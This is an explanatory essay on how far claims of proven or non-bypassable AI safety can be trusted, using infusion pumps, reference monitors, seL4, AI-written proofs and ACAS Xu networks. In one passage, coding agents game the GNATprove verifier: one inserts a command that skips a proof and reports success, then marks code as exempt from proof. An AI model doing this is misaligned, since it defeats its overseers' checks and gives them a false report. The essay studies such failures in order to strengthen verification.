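# Claims of provable or hardware-guaranteed AI safety: how to assess them and which assumptions they hide

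## What a safety proof claims and what it takes for granted

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Engineers use it for operating systems, aircraft software and other products in which a rare failure can kill people or expose secrets. Researchers and companies now claim that an AI safety mechanism is mathematically proven, correct by construction, or part of the hardware, so that no AI system or user can get around it. For example, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), subtitled "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break", describes a way to make AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf, such as by booking a hotel) supply a proof before each action.

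A correct safety proof shows only that a certain property holds if certain assumptions are true. People still have to check separately whether the assumptions are true and whether the property is the one they needed.

### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a manufacturer proves that its infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, never delivers more than 10 millilitres (ml) per hour. This imaginary pump is simple enough to show all the parts of a real guarantee at once.

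| Part | What it is | In the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need to be true in the world | The patient receives at most 10 milligrams (mg) of the drug per hour |
| Specification | The precise statement that the proof establishes | The pump delivers at most 10 ml of fluid per hour |
| Model | The mathematical description of the system that the proof is about | The control program, plus a motor that pushes out 0.1 ml at each step |
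| Proof | The argument from the model to the specification | No sequence of commands produces more than 100 motor steps in any hour |
| Verifier | The program or person that checks the argument | A proof-checking program |
| Assumptions | Whatever else must be true for the patient to be safe | The fluid contains 1 mg of drug per ml; the motor behaves as the model describes |

The proof shows only that the model satisfies the specification. The specification is about millilitres of fluid leaving a machine, while the requirement is about milligrams of drug in a patient, and the proof does not show that satisfying the specification also satisfies the requirement.

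### From the machine to the world

The distinction between requirements and specifications comes from requirements engineering, the study of how to determine what a system should do. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separated the machine that developers build from the environment where they install it. Requirements are conditions on the environment. The machine interacts with the environment only through what he called shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both, such as a switch turning on or a sensor reading changing. A specification is a condition on those shared phenomena alone, so a programmer can implement it without knowing anything else about the environment.

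Jackson uses a lift as an example. Its control computer can move the car only by switching a motor on and off, and can detect the car's position only through a sensor that is on when the car is between 8.25 inches below a floor and a quarter of an inch above it. After the motor stops, a rising car travels another 8 inches, which is a physical property of the lift that nobody programmed. So the computer runs the motor until the sensor comes on, switches it off, and the car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car travel 12 inches instead, it stops nearly 4 inches above the floor, although the computer has done exactly what its specification required.

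Jackson wrote the general relation as

E, S ⊢ R

where E is the set of assertions about the environment, S is the specification, R is the requirement, and the symbol ⊢ means "entails". Anyone who accepts E and S must be able to deduce R by logic, with no further knowledge of the environment. That last condition does a lot of work, because any extra fact that the deduction needs has to go into E, where people can see it and check it. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, puts the emphasis more strongly still: when it comes to requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

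A proof about a machine establishes that the machine satisfies S. Someone has to establish E by other means, such as measurement, inspection or long talks with people who know the domain. Jackson also warned that installing a system changes its surroundings, often in ways that are hard to predict. This can make an assertion in E false even if it was true at the time of the proof, so E has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running.

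For the pump, the missing piece of E is an assumption about the drug's concentration. The dose per hour is the flow multiplied by the concentration, so at 1 mg per ml, a flow of at most 10 ml per hour keeps the dose within the required limit of 10 mg per hour. If the pharmacy sends a bag with 2 mg per ml, the pump still delivers at most 10 ml per hour and the proof is still correct, but the patient can receive up to 20 mg per hour. Further checking of the pump's program would not reveal the problem, because the concentration appears in neither the program nor the proof.

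This failure is familiar in hospitals. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* explains that if a nurse programs an infusion pump with a lower concentration than the bag holds, the pump will deliver an overdose. It describes setting a "hard" minimum concentration, which staff cannot override, because a nurse may dismiss a "soft" warning as unimportant. This limit catches some errors, but it checks only the number the nurse typed, so a plausible number that is wrong for the bag will still pass.

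Proof is much better suited to faults inside the machine. The recall notice *Smiths Medical Recalls Medfusion 3500 and 4000 Syringe Pumps* describes a software error that could make the pump deliver too much or too little of a drug. This could happen only if staff interrupted a bolus or loading dose (a larger amount given at once), primed the pump and then restarted the infusion. Testers can easily miss a sequence like that, but a proof about every sequence of commands covers it if the model includes those commands.

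### What remains to be trusted

*Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system's hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. A narrower sense is more useful for judging a proof, in which the trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold and that the proof does not cover. For the pump, this would include the processor, the motor and the compiler, which translates the program that people wrote into instructions for the processor. Calling a component "trusted" means only that if it fails, the guarantee may fail too.

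ATIS's telecommunications glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* adds that correct enforcement depends on the correctness of the mechanisms, their protection, and "the correct input of parameters". The concentration that a nurse types into the pump is such a parameter.

The proof checker also belongs in the trusted computing base, since a faulty one could accept a false proof. This risk is tolerable because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the checker can be small. The scheme by Ciliberto and colleagues relies on this difference. An untrusted AI agent finds a proof, and a small program checks it and runs the action only if the proof is correct, so a careless or hostile agent gains nothing by submitting bad proofs. The parties still have to trust the checker, the software around it, and the descriptions of what each of the agent's tools does in the world.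 Ciliberto and colleagues list these assumptions openly, unlike many who claim guaranteed safety.

### The reference monitor, and the word "non-bypassable"

Many proposed mechanisms for controlling AI are gates, components that stand between a system and some dangerous action and let through only what a rule permits. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report for the US Air Force, is the classic account of what such a gate needs. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program he liked. In modern terms, that is a threat model, a stated list of what an adversary can and cannot do.

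The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that carries this out:

- It must be tamperproof, because an attacker who can alter the check has destroyed its value.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same conditions.
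- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

The second condition is usually called complete mediation, the name Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In general terms, it means that every route to the forbidden effect passes through the safety mechanism.

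Anderson showed how a real system fell short. The hardware of the HIS 635, a large computer of the time, confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write files, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off. GCOS III could not count as the monitor itself either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several teams of testers had already broken into it.

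People who call a mechanism "non-bypassable" are asserting the first two of Anderson's conditions together. There must be no route around the check, and no way to disable or rewrite it, since rewriting a check is just another way past it. The word leaves out the requirement of small size, and that is the condition that would allow an outsider to confirm the other two. Failed attacks are a poor substitute. Anderson wrote of the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers that, even if a team failed, one could conclude only that the security of the system was unknown. (None of the known teams had failed.)

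Even a perfect reference monitor rests on assumptions. Anderson's assumes that the system has correctly identified each user, that guards and locks protect the machine and its terminals, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. It also enforces whatever list of permissions people give it, just as the pump enforces whatever flow limit it is given. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), observes that if the mechanism is correct and unalterable, the remaining concern is which accesses somebody authorised.

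### How strong a claim is

Guarantees also differ in the kind of property they establish. A safety property holds if a specified bad event never happens, and a liveness property holds if some good event eventually happens. A convergence property holds if a process eventually approaches a target, but it doesn't restrict what the process does along the way or ensure that the target is good.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave exact definitions of safety and liveness properties. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P has some finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy P. The violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment. P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies P. "The alarm eventually sounds"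 is a liveness property, because the alarm could still sound after any finite period of silence. "The alarm sounds within five seconds of a blockage" is a safety property, because once five seconds pass in silence, nothing later can satisfy it.

Convergence is a liveness property by this test. A pump whose error shrinks towards zero over months satisfies a convergence theorem even if it gave a fatal dose on its first day.

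Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a reader can ask which of the two a proof covers. The pump's limit of 10 ml per hour is purely a safety property, and a pump that never switches on satisfies it. A patient who needs the drug also needs a liveness guarantee that the pump will eventually deliver it, or better, a guarantee that it will do so by a deadline.

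Guarantees also differ in whether they are worst-case or probabilistic. A worst-case guarantee covers every behaviour the model allows, including behaviour an adversary chooses on purpose. The main theorem of Ciliberto and colleagues is a worst-case guarantee. Under its assumptions, the agreed constraints hold for any sequence of requests and proposed proofs. A probabilistic guarantee limits how often a bad event occurs, given some distribution of circumstances. If a pump overdoses with a probability of at most one in a million per hour of use, the bound permits an average of one overdose every ten hours across 100,000 pumps in constant use. The bound may also be worthless against an attacker, who will look for the rare circumstances that cause an overdose rather than draw them from the distribution in the proof.

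"Correct by construction" describes how engineers built a system and adds no new kind of property. They refine the specification step by step into a working product, showing at each step that the specification still holds, so the result needs no separate check at the end. Anderson recommended something close to this in 1972: define the threats, describe an ideal system that withstands them, and formally demonstrate at each stage of the design that it still matches the ideal. The method keeps errors from entering between the specification and the product, but it preserves any error in the specification itself. For example, a pump that is correct by construction for a limit of 10 ml per hour will still deliver 20 mg per hour from the stronger bag.

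### Where a guarantee can fail while its proof stands

A specification gap is a difference between the specification and the requirement. The pump has one because its proof concerns volume, while the patient's safety depends on dose. Ciliberto and colleagues explicitly assume that there is no such gap. Under this assumption, which they call adequacy, the world is safe whenever the system's records satisfy the contract. They accept that a perfectly accurate record can satisfy a contract that omits an important constraint, and that an agent pursuing its own ends will exploit any difference between the contract and the intention.

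A model gap is a difference between the system or world in the proof and the real one. In the pump's model, the motor pushes out 0.1 ml per step. If a nurse fits a wider syringe that releases 0.12 ml per step, the same 100 steps deliver 12 ml, and the pump violates its specification even though the proof contains no error. Ciliberto and colleagues call the corresponding assumption fidelity, which requires the system's records to remain a valid description of the world while the agent acts. In their example, the records show a payment as within budget, but the service has charged an extra fee.

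Which of these two gaps a failure exposes depends on how much the proof covers. If the manufacturer extended its proof to milligrams by writing "1 mg per ml" into the model, the stronger bag would expose a model gap instead of a specification gap. The patient would be no safer, but the assumption would be written down, where a pharmacist might notice it.

Incomplete mediation means that some route to the forbidden effect avoids the safety mechanism. RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo*, a copy of a recall record from April 2025, describes a case in a real infusion pump. The hospital sets a maximum dose, and the pump is supposed to raise an alert when somebody programs more. The manufacturer's internal testing found a workflow in one software version that could bypass the alert. A proof that the alert correctly compares the programmed dose with the maximum would still have been valid, because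 the comparison might never take place in that workflow. The route can also involve a second machine. If two of the imaginary pumps are connected to one patient and each delivers 10 ml per hour at the correct concentration, the patient receives 20 mg per hour even though both pumps are within their proven limits.

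## Proven software: the seL4 kernel and proofs written by AI

Anderson's panel wanted a security mechanism small enough for people to analyse completely, but the operating systems of 1972 were far too large. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a proof about seL4, a kernel that was small enough. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor and decides which program may use which memory and devices, so an error in it could undo every other protection on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to ordinary programs. It had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (the processor's own instructions in readable form).

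### From specification to C code

Gerwin Klein and colleagues described the proof in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). They wrote three descriptions of the kernel in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs:

- The abstract specification states what each kernel operation does, but not how. When the kernel has to choose which program runs next, for example, the specification allows any program that is ready.
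- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, including the rule for choosing the next program.
- The C code is the kernel itself, which the team translated into Isabelle with a mathematical definition of what each C construct does.

If B(X) is the set of behaviours that a description X allows, the team proved that

B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

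so the C code never does anything that the abstract specification forbids. To prove each step, they defined when a state of the more detailed description matches a state of the less detailed one. They then showed that if two states match and the detailed system takes a step, the other system can take a step that makes the states match again. Two systems that start in matching states therefore stay matched however long they run.

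This makes safety properties much easier to prove. If the abstract specification never allows a certain bad event, the C code can't produce it either, so nobody has to reason about the C code again. Secrecy is harder to prove, because a specification that lets the kernel run any ready program also allows a kernel whose choice depends on a secret, and another program could learn the secret by observing that choice. The team had to remove this freedom from the specification before they could prove, in 2013, that information flows only where the permissions allow.

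*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the whole effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for every line of C. Klein and colleagues attributed about 11 of those years to seL4 itself and the rest to reusable tools and libraries. Testing and early use of the C code had found 16 defects, and the proof found another 144. It also ruled out whole classes of error in the C code, such as buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), uses of invalid pointers, and operations that never finish.

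### What the team assumed, and what they later proved

Klein and colleagues stated their assumptions at the start of the paper. The table shows the status of the main ones by 2014, when they published a longer account, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

| Assumption | Position by 2014 |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | Proven unnecessary for the verified C functions, on one type of ARM processor |
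| Kernel operations finish quickly enough | A separate analysis of the compiled kernel gave upper limits on their duration |
| The assembly code is correct | Still an assumption |
| The processor works as its manual describes, and the kernel manages its caches correctly | Still an assumption |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the state where the proof begins | Still an assumption |
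| No device writes to memory without going through the processor, unless its driver is trustworthy | Still an assumption |

In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein checked the binary (the file of processor instructions) that an ordinary compiler had produced from seL4, rather than proving the compiler correct in general. They used automatic solvers to show that each function in the binary does what the corresponding C function does. A compiler mistake in that binary would have made the comparison fail, so a mathematical model of the ARM processor replaced the compiler in the trusted computing base.

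The hardware assumption has proved less reliable. The information-flow proof covers data that passes through memory and the kernel's records, but not data that a program can infer by timing its own operations. Researchers later found design flaws in many processors that leak secrets this way.

Even with every assumption true, seL4, like Anderson's reference monitor, enforces only the permissions that somebody has set.

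### Where the bugs are in proven systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three other systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

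Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proven part to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proven protocols, although protocols for coordinating several computers are hard to get right. So the proofs had worked, and the bugs were in the small amount of code and text around them. This also made the bugs easier to find. A testing tool that the researchers built for that boundary could detect 13 of them automatically.

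Experience with HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, has been similar over a much longer period. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that the library's developers generate 135,000 lines of code from verified source and add about 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, they twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C.

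*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes heavy automated testing of a program verified in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. In 105 million runs, testers found no memory errors in the application's own code. They found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

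Until recently, few organisations could afford a proof like seL4's. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the formal-methods company Theorem, used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Claude turned these tests, which check only the inputs that have been tried, into specifications that cover every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the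 program must exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes (MB), without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software"), and Rocq, an independent proof checker, confirmed that the proofs matched the specifications. A typical proof is therefore three times as long as the original seL4 proof, but it establishes much less. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's C code does, while a proof that a program doesn't crash would also hold for an image decoder that turned every photograph black, unless an assertion in the test checked the picture.

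The proofs concern compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But the code is for RISC-V, a processor design that few laptops or phones use, and it runs as a single thread in a mathematical model of Linux. On an Intel or ARM machine, the same library compiles to a different binary, to which the theorem doesn't directly apply. This model gap matters less for errors in the library's source code, which usually appear on every processor, so finding and fixing them helps all users. But the proof wouldn't rule out an error that the compiler introduces only for Intel processors.

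The attempt to prove these properties also exposed old defects, because a proof fails where the code is wrong. RBC-Ukraine describes a counter that could fall below zero and cause a program to write outside its memory during decompression, a flaw in the widely used XML reader libexpat, and a logical error that let a file bypass a loading restriction. One image-decoder bug appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer would be very unlikely to find it, since fuzzers try many small inputs quickly. Claude also repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions.

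These are good results, and maintainers can benefit from the repairs without reading a proof. But they don't quite amount to what Anthropic asks for in its introduction, "ways to prove that code is free of bugs". According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic itself says that formally verified software can still contain errors, because each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

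### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind tried to prove a stronger property of a smaller piece of software. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal chat app. The team wanted to show that the encryption code, as compiled into an ARM binary, computes exactly what its specification requires.

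AI agents first defined in Lean what each ARM instruction does and how memory and Linux processes behave. People and agents then wrote specifications of libsignal's cryptography, along with about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol. Finally, the agents wrote 5.3 million lines connecting that mathematics to the instructions in the binary, and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review.

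An image decoder that produced black squares could not pass a proof of this kind, because the specification determines the output. However, the article overstates the case when it calls earlier verified programs such as seL4 "bulletproof", and it includes a counterexample. If someone added code to the Signal app that copied each message before encryption, the proof about libsignal would still be correct, but the messages would no longer be private, because privacy depends on more than the encryption library.

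The DeepMind team reported that most of their effort went into specifications, and that deciding what to prove becomes the hard part once proofs are easy to produce.

### Correct proofs and wrong code

A project by a single engineer shows in more detail what can go wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how he had AI agents write security software, including encryption routines, secure network connections and a chat client, in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. The tool GNATprove breaks the claim that such a program is correct into many small statements, called proof obligations, and tries to prove each one. It proved all 49,280 for this software.

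These obligations cover different properties across the collection. For several basic routines, such as the AES cipher, Philipp reached functional correctness, meaning that the code computes the results specified by a mathematical model. For all the network protocols and post-quantum schemes (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers), GNATprove established only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflows or reads of uninitialised data.

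One of the post-quantum schemes was FrodoKEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key. It packs the bits of a message into a grid of numbers. The smallest version puts two bits in each number and the larger versions put in three or four, but the agent's code always used two. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the smallest version passed the official tests, which compare the program's output with known correct answers. Only the tests for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

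Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. GNATprove had shown only that FrodoKEM was free of run-time errors. A stronger proof, of functional correctness, could also have missed the bug if the agent had written the specification. An agent that misread the standard as requiring two bits everywhere could repeat the mistake there, and the proof would still succeed, so somebody has to compare the specification with the standard.

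The agent made another mistake in its version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each encryption key by joining four pieces of data in a fixed order and passing them through a hash function, which scrambles them into a key:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session identifier)

The agent swapped H and X. GNATprove again proved every obligation, because none of them covered the order. When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the initial exchange worked because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted message failed. If he had connected two copies of the agent's program instead, both would have made the same swap and the connection would have worked.

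Philipp's agents also interfered with the checking. When one could not prove some obligations for another scheme, ML-KEM, it inserted a command that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned the practice, but the agent then marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof instead. He could not ban that automatically because some code, such as the networking code, legitimately needs the exemption.

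Schemes such as the one by Ciliberto and colleagues rely on proofs from an untrusted agent. Even a sound checker gives no protection if the agent can edit the statement to be proved, so the agent must not be able to change the specification or the list of permitted assumptions.

### Which costs have fallen

AI has greatly reduced the human time needed to write proofs. Philipp estimates that a junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors, while he spent about six hours supervising an agent that did the same. He reduces this 40-fold saving to 20-fold to allow for review and preparation, and warns that this one comparison is only illustrative. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that verifying part of the programming language Move took 39,000 lines of proof and 27 working days, compared with an estimated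 five to six months without AI.

Other teams report similar speeds. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes agents that wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, mostly under one person's supervision. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), according to its title, coding agents moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. The original compiler, CompCert, took six years according to Tom's Hardware, though moving a finished proof is much easier than inventing one. None of these is a controlled experiment, and the people who did the work made most of the estimates. But the savings are so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were seriously wrong.

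Proof checkers have also become easier to trust. In November 2026 the Lean community used several independent checkers to examine a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations involved certified both the proof and the statement of the hypothesis, which have to be checked separately. Mathematicians have known what the Riemann hypothesis says for more than a century, but new software has no agreed statement of what it should do until somebody writes one.

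Writing that statement still takes a lot of expert work. Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified part of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, using 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of code (*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, 2026). AI agents wrote the proofs without help. They also helped turn the published cryptographic standards into formal specifications, but experts still had to design and review those specifications.

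A campaign to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language gives a rough measure of the difference. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers invited anyone to contribute proofs for cash rewards. Over sixteen months, contributors wrote 725 proof set-ups by hand for one of the tools, and growth in the number of contracts (statements of what a function needs and what it delivers) stalled in October 2025. The organisers then built a program that generated 16,748 set-ups, of which 11,970 passed.

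Those 11,970 functions are about a third of the library, but the checks cover only certain kinds of memory error and similar faults. The campaign verified just 989 functions against contracts. Automation worked well for the memory errors because every function must meet the same specification, which can be written without knowing what the function is for. The function must never access memory it has no right to access.

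### Do cheap proofs make software safe?

The best argument that they do concerns these general properties. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) recounts computer scientist Adam Chlipala's case for formal verification. AI has made software flaws easy to find, so most programs are no longer protected by not being worth an expert's time. Defenders who repair flaws one at a time must wait for the next one, whereas a proof rules out a whole category permanently. This argument is convincing for memory errors, and the evidence from seL4, the Lean program and Claude's 123 libraries supports it.

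It is weaker for errors that depend on a program's purpose. GNATprove could not have used a general rule to work out how many bits FrodoKEM puts in each number, or in which order SSH joins its data. Somebody has to supply such facts for each program, and proofs can't show that the facts are right.

One reply is that AI will write the specifications too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a relevant experiment. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. The model tried to find each bug by writing an informal proof that the code was correct and seeing where the argument failed. It found all 21 when the researchers told it the rule, but eight when it had to work out the rule from the code.

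The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty, because the rule also shows where to look. Models are also improving. Asked to review the code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and the later Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, although the newer models had probably seen some of the older bugs in training. Still, it is hard to infer what code should do from a version that contains a bug.

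Specifications are also hard to score automatically. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had Claude write specifications for a set of benchmark problems. They judged 98.8% of the specifications arguably valid, but the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3%. Somebody has to read the disputed specifications to decide which result is right. These were also short exercises with a reference answer, which most software doesn't have.

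Automating proofs may even remove a check that people provided as a by-product of proving by hand. While Klein and colleagues were proving seL4, they made some 300 changes to the abstract specification, often because a proof attempt revealed a mistake in the design. People who spend years on a proof get to know its specification very well. If an agent finishes the proof overnight, nobody gains that knowledge, and the agent may change the specification to make the proof succeed without telling anyone. Sistany points out that a proof obligation ends when somebody either proves it or weakens the specification. Developers close to a release date will be tempted to weaken the specification.

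The DeepMind team's experience suggests that some of this benefit can remain. The team found that writing specifications against real code stress-tested the published literature on the protocol. But it put most of its effort into those specifications, and a company that buys proofs to save effort may not.

Someone also has to check that the proven statement matches the software people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces evidence that a particular AI model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the system exists as a paper, a set of Lean definitions and running code, and that the team doesn't promise the three agree. People have to review the Lean statements by hand, with the help of a visual tool from the team.

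Ordinary checks caught the wrong specifications in Philipp's software: testing against official data for every version of a scheme, connecting the software to a program written by other people, and having a person compare the specification with the standard. Each check relied on a source other than the agent that wrote the code. An agent that writes its own tests can build the same misunderstanding into the code, the specification and the tests, so that all three agree.

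## Proven neural networks: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system

The programs in the last section consisted of instructions that a person or an AI agent had written for a purpose. A neural network instead multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this over many layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples. An engineer can read every weight and still not know how the network will respond to an input that was not among the examples.

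Verifying a neural network f means proving a statement of this form:

for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) satisfies a condition Y

The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. Even a small box contains far too many points to test one by one, so the verifier (the program that searches for the proof) has to handle all of them at once.

### A network with two neurons

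Many networks use a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. Take a network with one input x, two neurons a and b, and an output y:

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
y = a + b

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The claim is true because, whatever the sign of x, one neuron is 0 and the other equals the absolute value of x, so y is at most 1.

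The simplest verification method pushes the range of the input through the network one step at a time. Since x and −x are both in [−1, 1], a and b are both in [0, 1], and the method concludes that their sum y is in [0, 2]. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the method fails to prove a true property. It treats the neurons separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that they can't both be 1 at once.

The range [0, 2] is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every output the network can produce and some it can't. The method therefore can't prove a false property, such as "y never exceeds 0.9". The network outputs 1 when x is 1, so any range that contains all the real outputs must contain 1. Researchers call a verifier sound if it never accepts a false property.

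Splitting the input recovers the lost information. For x in [0, 1], a is in [0, 1] and b is 0, so y is in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], a is 0 and b is in [0, 1], so y is again in [0, 1]. Together, the two cases prove the property. But each neuron whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases, so n such neurons can require 2ⁿ cases.

### Ten properties of 45 small networks

ACAS Xu warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions and advises them which way to turn. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of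 advice, which are "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The system selects which network to run based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a bad answer between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of an early prototype of the networks. Each of a network's 300 neurons can be active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that would break the property. It lets neurons temporarily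 violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the neurons, only one case was possible for each of the others.

The table lists six of the ten properties, with the total time Reluplex took on the networks for which it reached an answer. Reluplex proved the other four properties.

| Property | Result | Time |
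|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proven for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proven for 1 network; false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proven for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
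| If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | Proven for the 1 network tested | 50 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time | – |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advice is the same turn or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The two properties were false for different reasons. The first had not allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, even for a distant intruder, and Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 networks were behaving acceptably. In the second case, Reluplex had found a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. The researchers planned to correct the fault by retraining.

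The Reluplex paper also tests local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if its answer stays the same when each coordinate of x changes by at most δ. At one of five test points, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could do so. Proof time rose steeply with δ. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

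### From good advice to avoiding a collision

The property that sounds most like a guarantee against collisions concerns an intruder straight ahead. It covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying almost directly at each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. At those speeds they meet in less than a second, and a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The proof does rule out an absurd answer, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, even the right answer comes too late to prevent a collision.

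None of the ten properties covers errors in the sensors that supply the five inputs, or what happens after the network gives its advice, such as a delay before the pilot or autopilot responds, the way the aircraft turns, or a change of course by the intruder. In Jackson's terms, these belong to the environment, and a proof that the advice prevents collisions would need assertions about all of them. Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

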